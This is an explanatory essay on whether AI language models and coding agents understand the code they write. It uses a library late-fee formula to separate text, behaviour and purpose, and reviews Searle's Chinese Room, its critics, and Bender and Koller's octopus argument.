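# Does AI understand the code and designs it produces? The Chinese Room objection and the evidence

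## What it could mean to understand a program

AI systems now write working software, and people disagree about whether these systems understand what they write. The disagreement can arise over even a very small job, such as a librarian's request for a program that calculates late fees. The system returns a line of code, the librarian runs it, and the fees are correct. One observer says the system understood the request. Another says it produced the right symbols and understood nothing. Both have seen the same request, code and fees, and another correct fee would not change either observer's mind.

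Specialists are divided in much the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the field as deeply split on whether such systems understand what they read and write. It cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers by Michael and colleagues, in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The textbook also describes the philosophical dispute as partly about words, so the terms need to be used carefully.

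### Language models and coding agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text by giving it a huge amount of writing, including program code, and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. They often train it further on feedback, such as people's ratings of its answers or the results of running its code. The model writes a program by predicting one piece of text, adding it to the text so far, and repeating.

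A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run the code it has written. A coding agent can do both because it combines a language model with a layer of ordinary software, which van Duijn and colleagues call the "harness". When the model outputs a request to read a file or run a test, the harness carries it out and returns the result as more text. This loop continues until the task is finished.

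This changes the question, because an agent can look up things that a bare model has to work out. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated 6,840 programming tasks of varying size and tested eight language models without tools and six coding agents on them. The bare models got worse as the tasks grew, while the agents mostly stayed near perfect and slipped only on tasks with very long lists of instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was tested both ways. Its accuracy fell when it had no tools, but as an agent it held steady on everything except those long lists. Some of the tasks depended on a value that takes up to 200 steps to compute. A bare model has to trace those steps in words, whereas an agent can run the code and read the answer.

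An agent that runs code and reads off the answer may not know what the code does. Human programmers also run code to see what happens, and nobody counts this as evidence that they don't understand it. But a claim about "the AI" may be true of the agent and false of the model inside it. Similarly, Van Duijn and colleagues note that a capacity missing from the bare model may appear once a harness surrounds it.

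### A late fee and the number three

Suppose the line of code that the librarian received is this one:

`fee = max(0, days - 3) * 0.20`

Here `days` is the number of days a book is late. The line subtracts 3, replaces any negative result with 0, and multiplies by 0.20. A book five days late costs (5 − 3) × 0.20 = 0.40. A book two days late costs nothing, since 2 − 3 is −1 and the larger of 0 and −1 is 0. Without the `max`, the fine for that book would be −0.20.

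The 3 is there because the library closes three days a week, and the librarians did not want to charge people for days when they could not return a book. That reason appears nowhere in the code. If the library decides to open on one of those days, the 3 should become a 2, and the fee for the book that is five days late should be (5 − 2) × 0.20 = 0.60.

Nobody could work out the new line by studying only the old one. A reader might know the programming language, compute any fee on request, and still not know that the opening hours matter. A second library might use the same line, but with the 3 as a grace period. If that library opens for an extra day, the 3 should stay the same, even though its code and past fees are identical to the first library's.

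The reason for the 3 also gives us a standard for judging whether the code is wrong. At the library with the grace period, the correct fee for a book fourteen days late is 11 × 0.20 = 2.20. The code charges the same amount at the library with the closed days, even though the book has been out through six closed days and subtracting all of them would give 8 × 0.20 = 1.60. We would have to ask the librarians there whether the difference is a mistake or the result of a rough rule they accepted because most books come back within the week.

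### Text, behaviour and purpose

So there are three different things to understand about even this one line: its text, its behaviour when it runs, and its purpose.

The text is a matter of syntax, which is the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, apart from their meaning. Someone who understands the text of the fee line can point out the variable, say what the brackets enclose, and see that deleting one bracket would stop the program from running.

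Semantics is the meaning of symbols. For a program, that meaning is its behaviour, or what it computes when it runs. A program's text can change without changing its behaviour. If a programmer replaces `days` with `x` throughout, the program still calculates the same fees.

Purpose is the need in the world that a program or design exists to meet. The fee line exists to charge people for keeping books too long, but not for closed days. Design intent, a closely related term, means the reasons behind a design's features, which determine how the design should change when requirements change. In the fee line, the design intent behind the 3 is to account for the closed days. The term also applies to machine parts. A hole in a bracket is positioned for a reason, which determines whether the hole should move when the bracket gets longer.

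Researchers who study how people learn to program use nearly the same division. The Block Model, proposed by the computing-education researcher Carsten Schulte, is a grid whose columns are text, execution and purpose and whose rows run from a single element to the whole program. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (Obermüller and Fraser, 2025) uses the grid to design 30 kinds of question about programs in Scratch, a beginners' language in which learners snap coloured blocks together. Software then generates the questions from the learner's own program. A question about text might ask which block controls a loop, and one about execution might ask how many times a statement runs. The program itself determines the answers to both. Questions about purpose ask for an explanation in the learner's own words, and Obermüller and Fraser note that teachers may expect different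 answers. The library line shows why, since 0.40 follows from the line but the closing days do not.

Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, a review of some fifty years of theory, distinguishes what code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. The last two in effect split purpose in two. For the book that is fourteen days late, the code charges 2.20, perhaps it should charge 1.60, and its author may not have considered a two-week delay at all. Letovsky and Soloway, whom Wyrich quotes, went as far as to say that the goal of understanding a program is to recover the intentions behind it. By their standard, a reader who can compute every fee but has never heard of the closed days does not yet fully understand the program.

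Human programmers seem to acquire these kinds of knowledge separately. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* summarises a theory by the psychologist Nancy Pennington, who distinguished a "program model", which follows the text, from a "domain model", which covers the program's goals and the things in the world it deals with. Wyrich recounts that in Pennington's experiments, even experts understood the order of a program's steps before they understood what the steps were for.

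Many studies that use the word "understanding" test only one of the three. For example, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares language models with people on deliberately obscured code, and uses correct prediction of a program's output as a proxy for understanding. That is sensible for a study of behaviour, but a reader could pass such a test on the fee line without knowing anything about the library.

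### Two senses of the word

Apart from the question of *what* a system understands, people mean at least two things by "understanding."

One kind of understanding is functional understanding, which means having a model of a thing and using it to predict, explain and change the thing correctly in new cases. A "model" here is an internal stand-in for the thing, whatever it consists of. Someone with functional understanding of the fee line could work out the fee for a book nine days late (1.20), explain why two days late costs nothing, and change the 3 to a 2 after learning about the opening hours. Functional understanding comes in degrees, and someone may understand much of the code's behaviour but very little of its purpose. Competent imitation, by contrast, produces correct output from recall or surface cues, without any model of what the code does or is for. A clerk who has merely memorised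 that five days late costs 0.40 can give the right fee for five days but can't work out the fee for nine.

Working code is weak evidence of understanding, even when a person submits it. Obermüller and Fraser observe that a student may have reached a correct program by trial and error, copied it from a classmate, or asked a language model for it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which people programmed with a coding agent, answered questions about their own code, and then extended it without the agent. The agents raised accuracy on the original task but lowered users' understanding and did not improve the extensions.

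Balepur and colleagues also define "code understanding" functionally, as learning how a program is built and reasoning about its behaviour to guide later edits. They measure the effort an agent puts into it by counting the steps in which the agent reads or analyses code. In a harder task, they had agents merge the shared logic of two classes (bundles of related functions) while preserving every difference between them. Accuracy fell as the code grew, and the follow-up analysis suggested that the agents relied too heavily on names. Establishing this failure of functional understanding doesn't require a view on whether an agent has a mind.

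Understanding of a program is still hard to measure. Wyrich found that hardly any experiments on code comprehension define the term, and that the few studies comparing the common measures mostly find no correlation between them. His own definition covers what "a person" infers from code, so applying it to a machine extends it.

The other sense comes from the philosopher John Searle, best known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules to answer questions in a script he cannot read. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) treats understanding in the literal sense as a mental state that has meaning for whoever is in it. Such a state has intentionality, which means that it is about something. A librarian who remembers why the 3 is there has a thought about a building with its doors shut. Searle holds that running a program can never by itself produce such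 a state. In his words, the computer has "a syntax but no semantics", so it prints 4 in reply to a sum without any idea that 4 means 4.

"Semantics" means more in that sentence than it does to programmers. A programmer who talks about the semantics of the fee line means which fees it produces. Searle is asking whether the symbols mean anything to the machine. The fee line has semantics in the programmer's sense whether or not Searle is right.

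Searle knew that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open and an adding machine "knows how" to add. He took these as metaphors, which people use naturally because tools extend their purposes. He also granted that understanding has degrees, and said he understood English fully, French less well and German even less. But he held that a computer, like an adding machine, has zero understanding.

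Searle writes in a footnote to his paper that understanding ordinarily implies both having certain mental states and those states being true or successful, and that his argument concerns only the having. Functional understanding concerns the success, and leaves open whether there is any mental state behind it. A new librarian who sincerely believes that the 3 is a grace period has a thought about the library, which is the kind of state Searle's argument concerns. But she lacks functional understanding, because when the opening hours change she will leave the 3 alone and the fees will be wrong.

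*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which is embodied and experiential. It holds that language models lack the second kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, Searle came to state his conclusion in terms of consciousness as well as intentionality, and someone who rejects the link between the two could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

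Much of the dispute comes from switching between the functional sense of "understand" and Searle's. Searle aimed his paper at programs by Roger Schank, a Yale researcher, that answered questions about short stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Schank explaining in 1978 that by "understand" he meant that his program could build a linked causal chain of what took place in a story. One can check that claim by inspecting the chain, and accept it while agreeing that the program understands nothing in Searle's sense. Steven Pinker, the cognitive psychologist, went further and held that Searle was only exploring facts about the English word. But some of the disagreement was real. Searle cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, as claiming that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings, which contradicts his own view.

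With coding agents, the slide can go in either direction. Suppose an agent is told the new opening hours, changes the 3 to a 2 and explains why. Concluding that the closed days therefore *mean* something to the agent requires a further premise about minds, which the corrected fee does not establish. Someone else may argue that the agent only handles symbols, and so will fail to update the number when the hours change. Searle's argument does not support that prediction about performance, because he assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The librarian can find out whether an agent would change the 3 by telling it the new hours.

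## Searle's room, asked to write a program

Searle's argument was a response to programs that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. Schank's group had given them "scripts", stored descriptions of what usually happens when people eat out, so that they could fill in details missing from a story. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. People can infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could print the same answer when asked. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle set out to refute both claims, though he noted that he was not attributing them to Schank.

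Searle called the view behind these claims "strong AI". It holds that a computer with the right program has a mind in the same sense that people do. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

### The man in the room

Searle tests strong AI by imagining that he does the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by shape alone and for choosing which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually the rules are so good and he is so practised that his answers match those of a native speaker.

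They also pass him stories and questions in English, which he answers well because he speaks English. Both sets of answers look equally good to people outside the room, but he knows that the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about. When he answers in Chinese, he has everything that Schank's computer has, yet he understands nothing of the story. He argues that the computer therefore doesn't understand it either.

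Others had imagined running a program by hand before Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Alan Turing described a chess-playing "paper machine" in 1948, in which a person follows written steps without needing to know how to play chess. In a Soviet story from 1961, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to each other for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

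### Two forms of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia condenses the 1980 argument into a short reductio, an argument that refutes a view by drawing a false consequence from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The reasoning is valid, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every system. But it depends on the premise that Searle is the system running the program, which many of his critics deny.

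In a book of 1984 Searle gave a more general argument, which does not mention rooms at all. He restated it for a wider audience in *Scientific American*. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, calls the premises "axioms":

1. Programs are syntactic. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about the last presidential election is about that election.
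3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and does not suffice for it.
4. So no program is, by itself, enough to make a mind.

If a program supplies only syntax, and syntax cannot supply contents, then a program leaves out something that every mind has. The Chinese Room now illustrates premise 3, because the man has all the syntax he needs and still lacks the meanings.

### A slip of paper about late fees

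Suppose the slips under the door now come from a librarian, who explains in Chinese that her library closes three days a week and asks for a program to calculate late fees. The operator consults his rules and hands back `fee = max(0, days - 3) * 0.20`.

The code has to be as opaque to the man in the room as the Chinese is, or he might guess something from the word `fee`. So every symbol, including the letters and digits of the code, reaches him as its number on a list he has never seen. A clerk outside turns the numbers he hands back into text. A language model similarly handles pieces of text as numbers.

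Schank's group wrote its restaurant scripts by hand, but the operator's rule book for a language model would consist mostly of numbers set by training, and he would spend his time multiplying and adding them. Suppose a small model has a billion of these numbers and uses each in one multiplication for every piece of text. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, he would need nearly 32 years to produce the first piece of the fee line.

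This is an absurd way to get a program, but the room's output is now realistic. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed Searle's argument as useless because he considered a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker science fiction. Today a librarian can type such a request and get working code.

Asking for code instead of answers about hamburgers changes how the output can be checked. Somebody who reads Chinese has to judge whether an answer about a story is right, but the librarian can run the fee line. Typing 5 gives 0.40, and without the `max` the line would sooner or later produce a negative fee, regardless of what anyone thought of the code. Running the line tests only what it computes, though. A car park that gives three free hours and charges 0.20 for each hour after that could use the same line, with `days` standing for hours.

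The operator still doesn't know that he has written a program, let alone one for a library. If the librarian sends back a test result, he sees only more entry numbers and can't tell whether the program passed or failed. He may follow his rules and hand back a corrected line without learning that there was a mistake.

### The system and the virtual mind

According to the systems reply, which Searle first heard at Berkeley, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

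Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". Searle also thought that the reply would attribute understanding to things that plainly lack it. His stomach takes things in, processes them and passes things out, so one could describe it as running a program, but nobody wants to say that it understands.

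The philosopher Jack Copeland found a gap in the memorising argument. Something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese even though Searle does not, just as parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball even if we can't solve them ourselves. Copeland seems right that Searle cannot infer that the system lacks understanding merely because it is now part of him. But this doesn't show that the system understands Chinese, and Searle complained that defenders of the reply insist without argument that it does.

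A coding agent is a system in this sense, since van Duijn and colleagues define it as a language model plus a harness. The systems reply is sensible if we are asking about functional understanding, because the agent can find and repair a fault even though the model cannot run a test and the harness cannot write a correction. If we mean understanding in Searle's sense, he would have the operator memorise the harness too, run the fee line in his head, and arrive at the entry numbers for 0.40 without knowing that anybody owed anything.

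Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested in 1980 that a running program might create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the system. This virtual mind reply gives up the claim that the system itself understands. Similarly, a game console can run a clever character and a stupid one without being clever or stupid itself.

David Cole developed this by asking what the conversation would be like. If people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be Searle's. The same room might also answer questions in Korean, and those answers might express different memories and opinions. The Chinese and Korean answerers might each deny knowing the other's language. It would be odd to attribute all these answers to a single mind, and especially to Searle's.

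Searle does not address this by name in his 1980 paper. He comes closest in a passage on "subsystems", where he says that his English-speaking part knows the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese part knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that this does not rule out two separate minds existing at once. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose sided with Searle, finding it very implausible that working through an algorithm should produce an understanding that does not affect the consciousness of the person doing the work.

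Cole's reasoning fits language models fairly well. The same model can serve two libraries at once, one where the 3 stands for closed days and one where it is a grace period. Unless someone has connected the two conversations, the model can't usefully answer a question in one about the other library. So if anything here understands why the 3 is there, it belongs to a conversation and not to the model's stored numbers. Whether anything does understand it is very uncertain, and Cole's argument doesn't resolve that.

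### Sensors and neurons

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one. People who make the robot reply therefore grant that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting it in a robot with cameras and limbs.

Searle noticed that the robot reply already concedes that understanding depends on more than handling symbols. He also thought that adding a robot body wouldn't produce understanding. Suppose that some of the symbols reaching the man come from the robot's camera, and that some of those he hands out move its arms. He doesn't know either fact, so the camera only gives him more symbols to handle.

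Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, granted that running the right program is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought Searle had shown only that a link to the world doesn't supply what is missing when a little man sits in the middle of it. Other links might, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which kind would. This is the best answer Searle's critics have on this point. Many philosophers hold that words and thoughts get their meaning at least partly from their causal connections to things, a view Searle resisted.

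A coding agent resembles a robot whose surroundings are files and whose camera is the test report. Searle's point applies again, because the operator doesn't recognise a test report as one. Fodor's point also applies, because a fault in the code causes the report, and the report causes the next edit. This may or may not amount to grounding, but the loop includes only the code's behaviour, not the library's closed doors.

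Another group, at Berkeley and MIT, proposed a program that would simulate every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. In reply, Searle replaced the rule book with water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and had the man turn the taps. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the plumbing understands them. Searle said such a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

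A story about a patient called Otto makes this harder to accept. A disease destroys one of his neurons, and surgeons replace it with an artificial one that Searle operates by radio from his room. The replacement does exactly what the original did, so the rest of Otto's brain works as before. More of his neurons then fail and are replaced in the same way. If Otto's understanding disappears, when does it go, and would he notice? Searle has to say that it can disappear without any change in what Otto says or does.

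Language models are neural networks, but their developers did not copy anyone's brain, so the brain simulator reply doesn't apply to them as it stands. Paul and Patricia Churchland and Andy Clark held a related view that does apply. They agreed with Searle about Schank's programs but thought that networks, which don't work by hand-written rules for symbols, were different. Searle answered by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers, each doing the work of a few nodes in a network. He also pointed out that a step-by-step machine can compute anything that a parallel network can, so one man could do all the work given enough time. I think he was right that networks are not exempt from his argument. But the Churchlands also used the systems reply, observing that no single neuron in a brain understands English either.

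### Evidence from behaviour, and from intuition

According to the other minds reply, we judge whether people understand by their behaviour, so we should also credit understanding to a computer that behaves as well. Searle answered in a few lines that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they have it.

Searle agreed that if a robot had a brain-shaped computer and behaved exactly like a human, we would be unable to resist crediting it with a mind until we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

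The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Searle's reply may be too short. If understanding requires a conscious state that makes no difference to behaviour, then natural selection could not have selected for it, because predators, mates and fellow members of the tribe could never have told who had it and who didn't. We would also find it hard to judge whether an extraterrestrial who spoke good English understood it, since we could not assume that the extraterrestrial was made as we are.

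Suppose the librarian hires a programmer, who asks sensible questions about the closed days and writes the fee line. The librarian will assume that the programmer has thoughts about the library, partly because of the questions and partly because the programmer is another human. With a coding agent, she has only its questions and code to go on. They may be excellent evidence that the agent will change the 3 correctly next month, but they are weaker evidence that it has thoughts. Developers train language models on text by people who had thoughts, so we would expect such a model to sound thoughtful whether or not it has thoughts itself.

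Critics have also questioned whether we should trust our reaction to the room. The philosopher Ned Block objected that Searle's case depends on an intuition that certain things do not think, and that intuitions sometimes have to give way. The Churchlands illustrated this with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible waves. Steven Pinker thinks that Searle similarly slowed the computation down until nobody would recognise it as understanding.

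Searle denied that he was relying on common sense. He said that physicists can explain how electromagnetic waves make light, but that symbols considered simply as symbols have no physical powers to discover.

Maudlin, who was no ally of Searle's, doubted that speed mattered. If we met creatures who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Still, I don't know how far to trust anyone's intuition about a man who needs 32 years to produce the first fragment of a line of code. It seems clear that the man would not learn about libraries, but much less clear that nothing else in the arrangement understands.

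### What a program does when it runs

The replies so far could apply to almost any theory of the mind as a machine. Two others are specifically about programs, and they matter more for a system that writes programs.

In *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden rejects both Searle's claim that computational theories are purely formal and his claim that computer hardware obviously lacks the right causal powers. She points out that the man in the room must understand the rule book, which is in English (Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04* reproduces the passage). He doesn't need the word "restaurant", but he needs words such as "find", "compare" and "two", and he has to understand conditional sentences to follow a rule about what to do when he sees a "squoggle". This small part of English corresponds to the programming language of a computer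 that gives the same answers. On her argument, then, there is some understanding in the room, although not of Chinese.

Boden calls this the English reply. *Weak Strong AI*, a paper defending it, concludes that Searle's room cannot rule out the more modest claim that a computer can achieve *some* understanding just by running a program.

One objection is that the man understood English before he entered the room, but a computer chip did not. In a chip, changes in some voltages cause changes in others, and nothing reads the instructions. Removing the man may therefore remove the only thing in the room that understood the rules.

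Boden also argued, without relying on the man in the room, that the effects a program has when it runs give it a "toehold in semantics". She meant a causal kind of semantics, in which the meaning of an instruction lies in what it makes the machine do, not the kind in which symbols stand for things in the world, as "hamburger" stands for hamburgers. Course notes on Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Boden's Reply* page put the point in terms of procedures, saying that a program is not purely formal because it takes in information and makes events happen that depend on that information.

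Boden's causal semantics explains the fee line's behaviour but not its purpose. When a computer reaches `max`, it keeps the larger of two numbers, which is what `max` means to a programmer, because the machine's designers connected the instruction to that operation. The word `days` has no comparable link to days. It labels a place in memory that holds a number, and the car park can store hours there instead.

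A coding system also complicates her picture because it involves two programs. The operator's rule book makes him shuffle entry numbers, and the fee line he writes makes the librarian's computer charge fees. If he never learns what happened when the line ran, its effects are not part of what his rules do. But if an agent runs the line and revises it based on the results, those effects influence its work. I think this is a reason to credit the agent with more functional understanding of behaviour than a bare model has, and Searle could agree without giving up any of his argument.

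The philosopher David Chalmers attacked the three-premise argument with a parody about baking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports. Set side by side, the two arguments have the same shape:

| Searle | Chalmers's parody |
|---|---|
| Programs are syntactic. | Recipes are syntactic. |
| Syntax does not suffice for mental contents. | Syntax does not suffice for crumbliness. |
| Minds have contents. | Cakes are crumbly. |
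| So running a program does not suffice for a mind. | So following a recipe does not suffice for a cake. |

The argument in the right-hand column must be wrong, because people follow recipes and get cakes. The recipe itself is not crumbly, but the conclusion is about *following* the recipe, which involves flour and an oven. Likewise, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed, a program on a shelf cannot even add. A running program is a physical process, and even if the program's text is pure syntax, it doesn't follow that the process is.

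Searle had already answered an argument of this kind from the Churchlands with a dilemma. A program considered as something abstract has no causal powers, while the physical machine that runs it has plenty. But strong AI holds that only the program matters and the machine's physical details are irrelevant, so its supporters cannot appeal to what the machine's physics contributes.

This counts against some versions of strong AI. It also exposes a weakness in the parody, because a cook who used sand instead of flour would not get a cake, whereas a program is supposed to work in any material. Chalmers can reply that not just any material will do, because its parts must causally affect one another in the pattern the program specifies.

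Searle imagined a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. If it ran the fee line, it would return 0.40 for a book five days late, just as a laptop would. If it simulated a rainstorm, nobody would get wet. So only some results can be reproduced in a different material. Searle thinks understanding is like the rain, and his opponents think it is more like the fee. The recipe parody shows that Searle can't rule out the program just because it is written in symbols, but it doesn't show which comparison is right.

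### Whose goal is it?

Searle might not even accept that the beer cans calculate a fee. He might say that they end up in an arrangement that *we* read as 0.40. This comes from his distinction between intrinsic (also called "original") and derived intentionality. The librarian's thought about her closed library is about the library whether or not anyone else knows of it. The sentence "We close three days a week" is about the library only because people use and understand it that way. On Searle's view, a computer's states are like the sentence, and any meaning they have comes from the people who write the programs, type the requests and read the output.

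On Searle's view, the agent's goals are borrowed too. When the librarian asks for a program that charges for late books but not for closed days, the aim is hers. The agent may copy it into a plan, break it into steps and work through them for an hour, but the plan is about late fees only in the borrowed way that her note was. A borrowed goal can still guide the work as closely as anyone likes, but the librarian's purpose sets the standard for success. If the line charges 2.20 for a book that is two weeks late and she wanted 1.60, the agent has failed by her purpose, and on this view it has no purpose of its own to fail or succeed by.

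An agent sometimes writes text that no human reads. It might leave itself a note to check the opening hours, act on it, and delete it. Searle could say that the note derives its meaning from the language it is written in, or from how a reader would interpret it. Someone who doubts his distinction will find it strange that the meaning of a note nobody reads should depend on readers, when the librarian's message plainly prompted the note and the note led the agent to change the code.

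Several philosophers reject the distinction or draw it elsewhere. Dennett held that all intentionality is derived, including our own, and that we ascribe it because it helps us predict behaviour. Others think that something can be about a thing without anyone interpreting it. On this view, a photograph of Turing is of Turing because of how it was made, even if everyone who sees it takes him for someone else. Similarly, when a library's scanner records a returned book, the record is about that book before anyone looks at it.

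Fred Dretske took a position in between. He agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add, and that we do the adding with their help. But he thought that real content comes from the right kind of history, through natural selection or learning. Most machines have no such history, although his account seems to leave room for artificial systems that learn. A language model goes through something its developers call learning. Dretske's account does not settle whether predicting text is the right kind of learning, or whether it could give a model thoughts about libraries as well as about words.

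### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Searle died in 2025, and his argument is now illustrated with systems he did not have in mind when he wrote it. Bishop and Nasuto, who defend him, write mainly about consciousness in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026). They connect his reply about robots with recent work by Alexander Lerchner, who describes a "transduction fallacy". Sensors turn light or pressure into voltages, which a converter turns into numbers. The program works on these numbers, and motors turn the results back into movement. The program handles only numbers, so on this account a robot's controller is as cut off from the world as the man in the room.

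Bishop and Nasuto's example is a robot, but the argument extends easily to a coding agent. The model receives the librarian's message, the contents of a file and the report of a failed test as numbers, which it multiplies. A critic can ask whether this proves too much, since the eye also turns light into electrical signals, and the brain receives nothing else. Bishop and Nasuto answer that consciousness depends on how a living body organises and maintains itself, whereas calling something a computation depends on what an observer chooses to count as its states.

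The claim about observers goes back to Searle, who said in the 1990s that one could interpret the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. Chalmers, Block and others reply that a computer must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it did not receive. A laptop that has just returned 0.40 for five days would have returned 1.20 for nine, whereas nothing similar is true of a wall. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge modern theories that tie computation to real mechanisms, but maintain that an observer must still decide where the mechanism begins and ends. For the fee line, I find Chalmers and Block more convincing. The laptop subtracts 3 however anyone interprets it, though the connection between the 3 and a library may be a matter of interpretation.

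The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which now discusses language models, gives ample room to the critics' side. It argues that if such systems can diagnose better than doctors and argue better than lawyers, the complaint that they understand nothing begins to look like sour grapes. In 2023 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made the more limited claim that chatbots understand some of what they produce in the way that people understand quantum mechanics. People can use the equations to make predictions without deeply grasping why the equations are as they are. This is close to functional understanding, and a system could have it while knowing what the fee line will charge but not why.

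Schank, whose programs started the argument, moved in the opposite direction, and by 2015 he was saying that no computer can understand what you tell it.

The encyclopedia also recounts a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT, when asked, said that it understood English words, but then said that Searle's argument applied to it and that it did not truly understand meaning. The entry treats the inconsistency as a sign that the system could not yet pass for a person. I doubt that either answer is evidence about whether it understands, since people have written both things many times and a model trained on their writing can produce either.

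The entry then raises a more serious difficulty for Searle. If developers removed such slips and a system used language as well as people do in every situation, no test could detect that it lacked "real" understanding, and the lack would make no difference to anything we use language for. Searle could accept all of this, because he designed the room so that no test would reveal the lack. A librarian who wants correct fees would have no practical reason to care whether the system understands, though she might have another kind of reason if she wondered whether there was anyone there to thank.

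### If the premises are true

If we accept Searle's three premises, he has shown that no program is enough by itself to make a mind. In his 1990 article he said he had not tried to prove that computers cannot think, or that only living things can, though people often credit him with proving more than he did. He counted brains as machines and thought it an open question whether machines made of other materials could think. He also accepted that his argument did not rule out a computer that gives off consciousness as it gives off heat, although he considered the idea scientifically out of the question. In that case, the consciousness would come from the machine's physics and not from its program. So his conclusion about a coding agent is that running its program could not be *what makes* it understand the librarian.

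Few of Searle's critics deny that minds have contents of some sort. The premise he relied on most is that syntax does not suffice for semantics. He called it a logical truth in the 1990 article, and he again rested the whole argument on it in a later paper on whether the brain is a digital computer. Yet according to Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies*, Searle wrote in 1994 that the Chinese Room was an attempt to prove this premise. It is hard to see why a logical truth would need a thought experiment to prove it.

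I think the premise can be read in two ways. It may mean only that symbols considered apart from any meaning have no meaning. That is true by definition, but it tells us about a running computer only if a running program is nothing more than symbols considered in this way. Boden and Chalmers deny this, so the argument then depends on the premise that programs are syntactic. The premise may instead mean that no physical process could come to have contents because of the program it carries out. This would defeat strong AI, but it is not true by definition, and Searle's only support for it is the man who still cannot read Chinese. His example is enough only if we can be sure that nothing in the room understands what he doesn't.

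## Bender and Koller's Java test

Searle assumed that the answers from his room were as good as a native speaker's. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that they would not stay that good. On their view, a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, and a sensitive enough test would expose this. One of their tests is to train a model only on Java source code and then ask it what a program will output. Unlike Searle's argument, theirs makes a claim about performance, so experiments can bear on it.

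### Form and intent

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything about language that one can observe, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. When people talk, that something is a communicative intent, which is whatever the speaker wants to convey or get done. They write the relation as

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i.

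The librarian's sentence "We close three days a week" has a conventional meaning, which is the same whoever writes it and concerns only the opening hours. Her intent was different: she wanted the program not to charge for the days the library is closed. A human programmer infers that intent by remembering that she asked for a fee calculator and guessing why she would mention her hours. Bender and Koller think that listeners infer intents so readily that they credit machines with intents the machines don't have.

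In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus fails here, since it has no idea what a stick or a bear is. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

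Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, doubt that this is a good test. A model might have picked up advice about bears and sticks from the web, and a person who understands English perfectly might have nothing useful to suggest. They conclude that such a test can give evidence of understanding but cannot define it.

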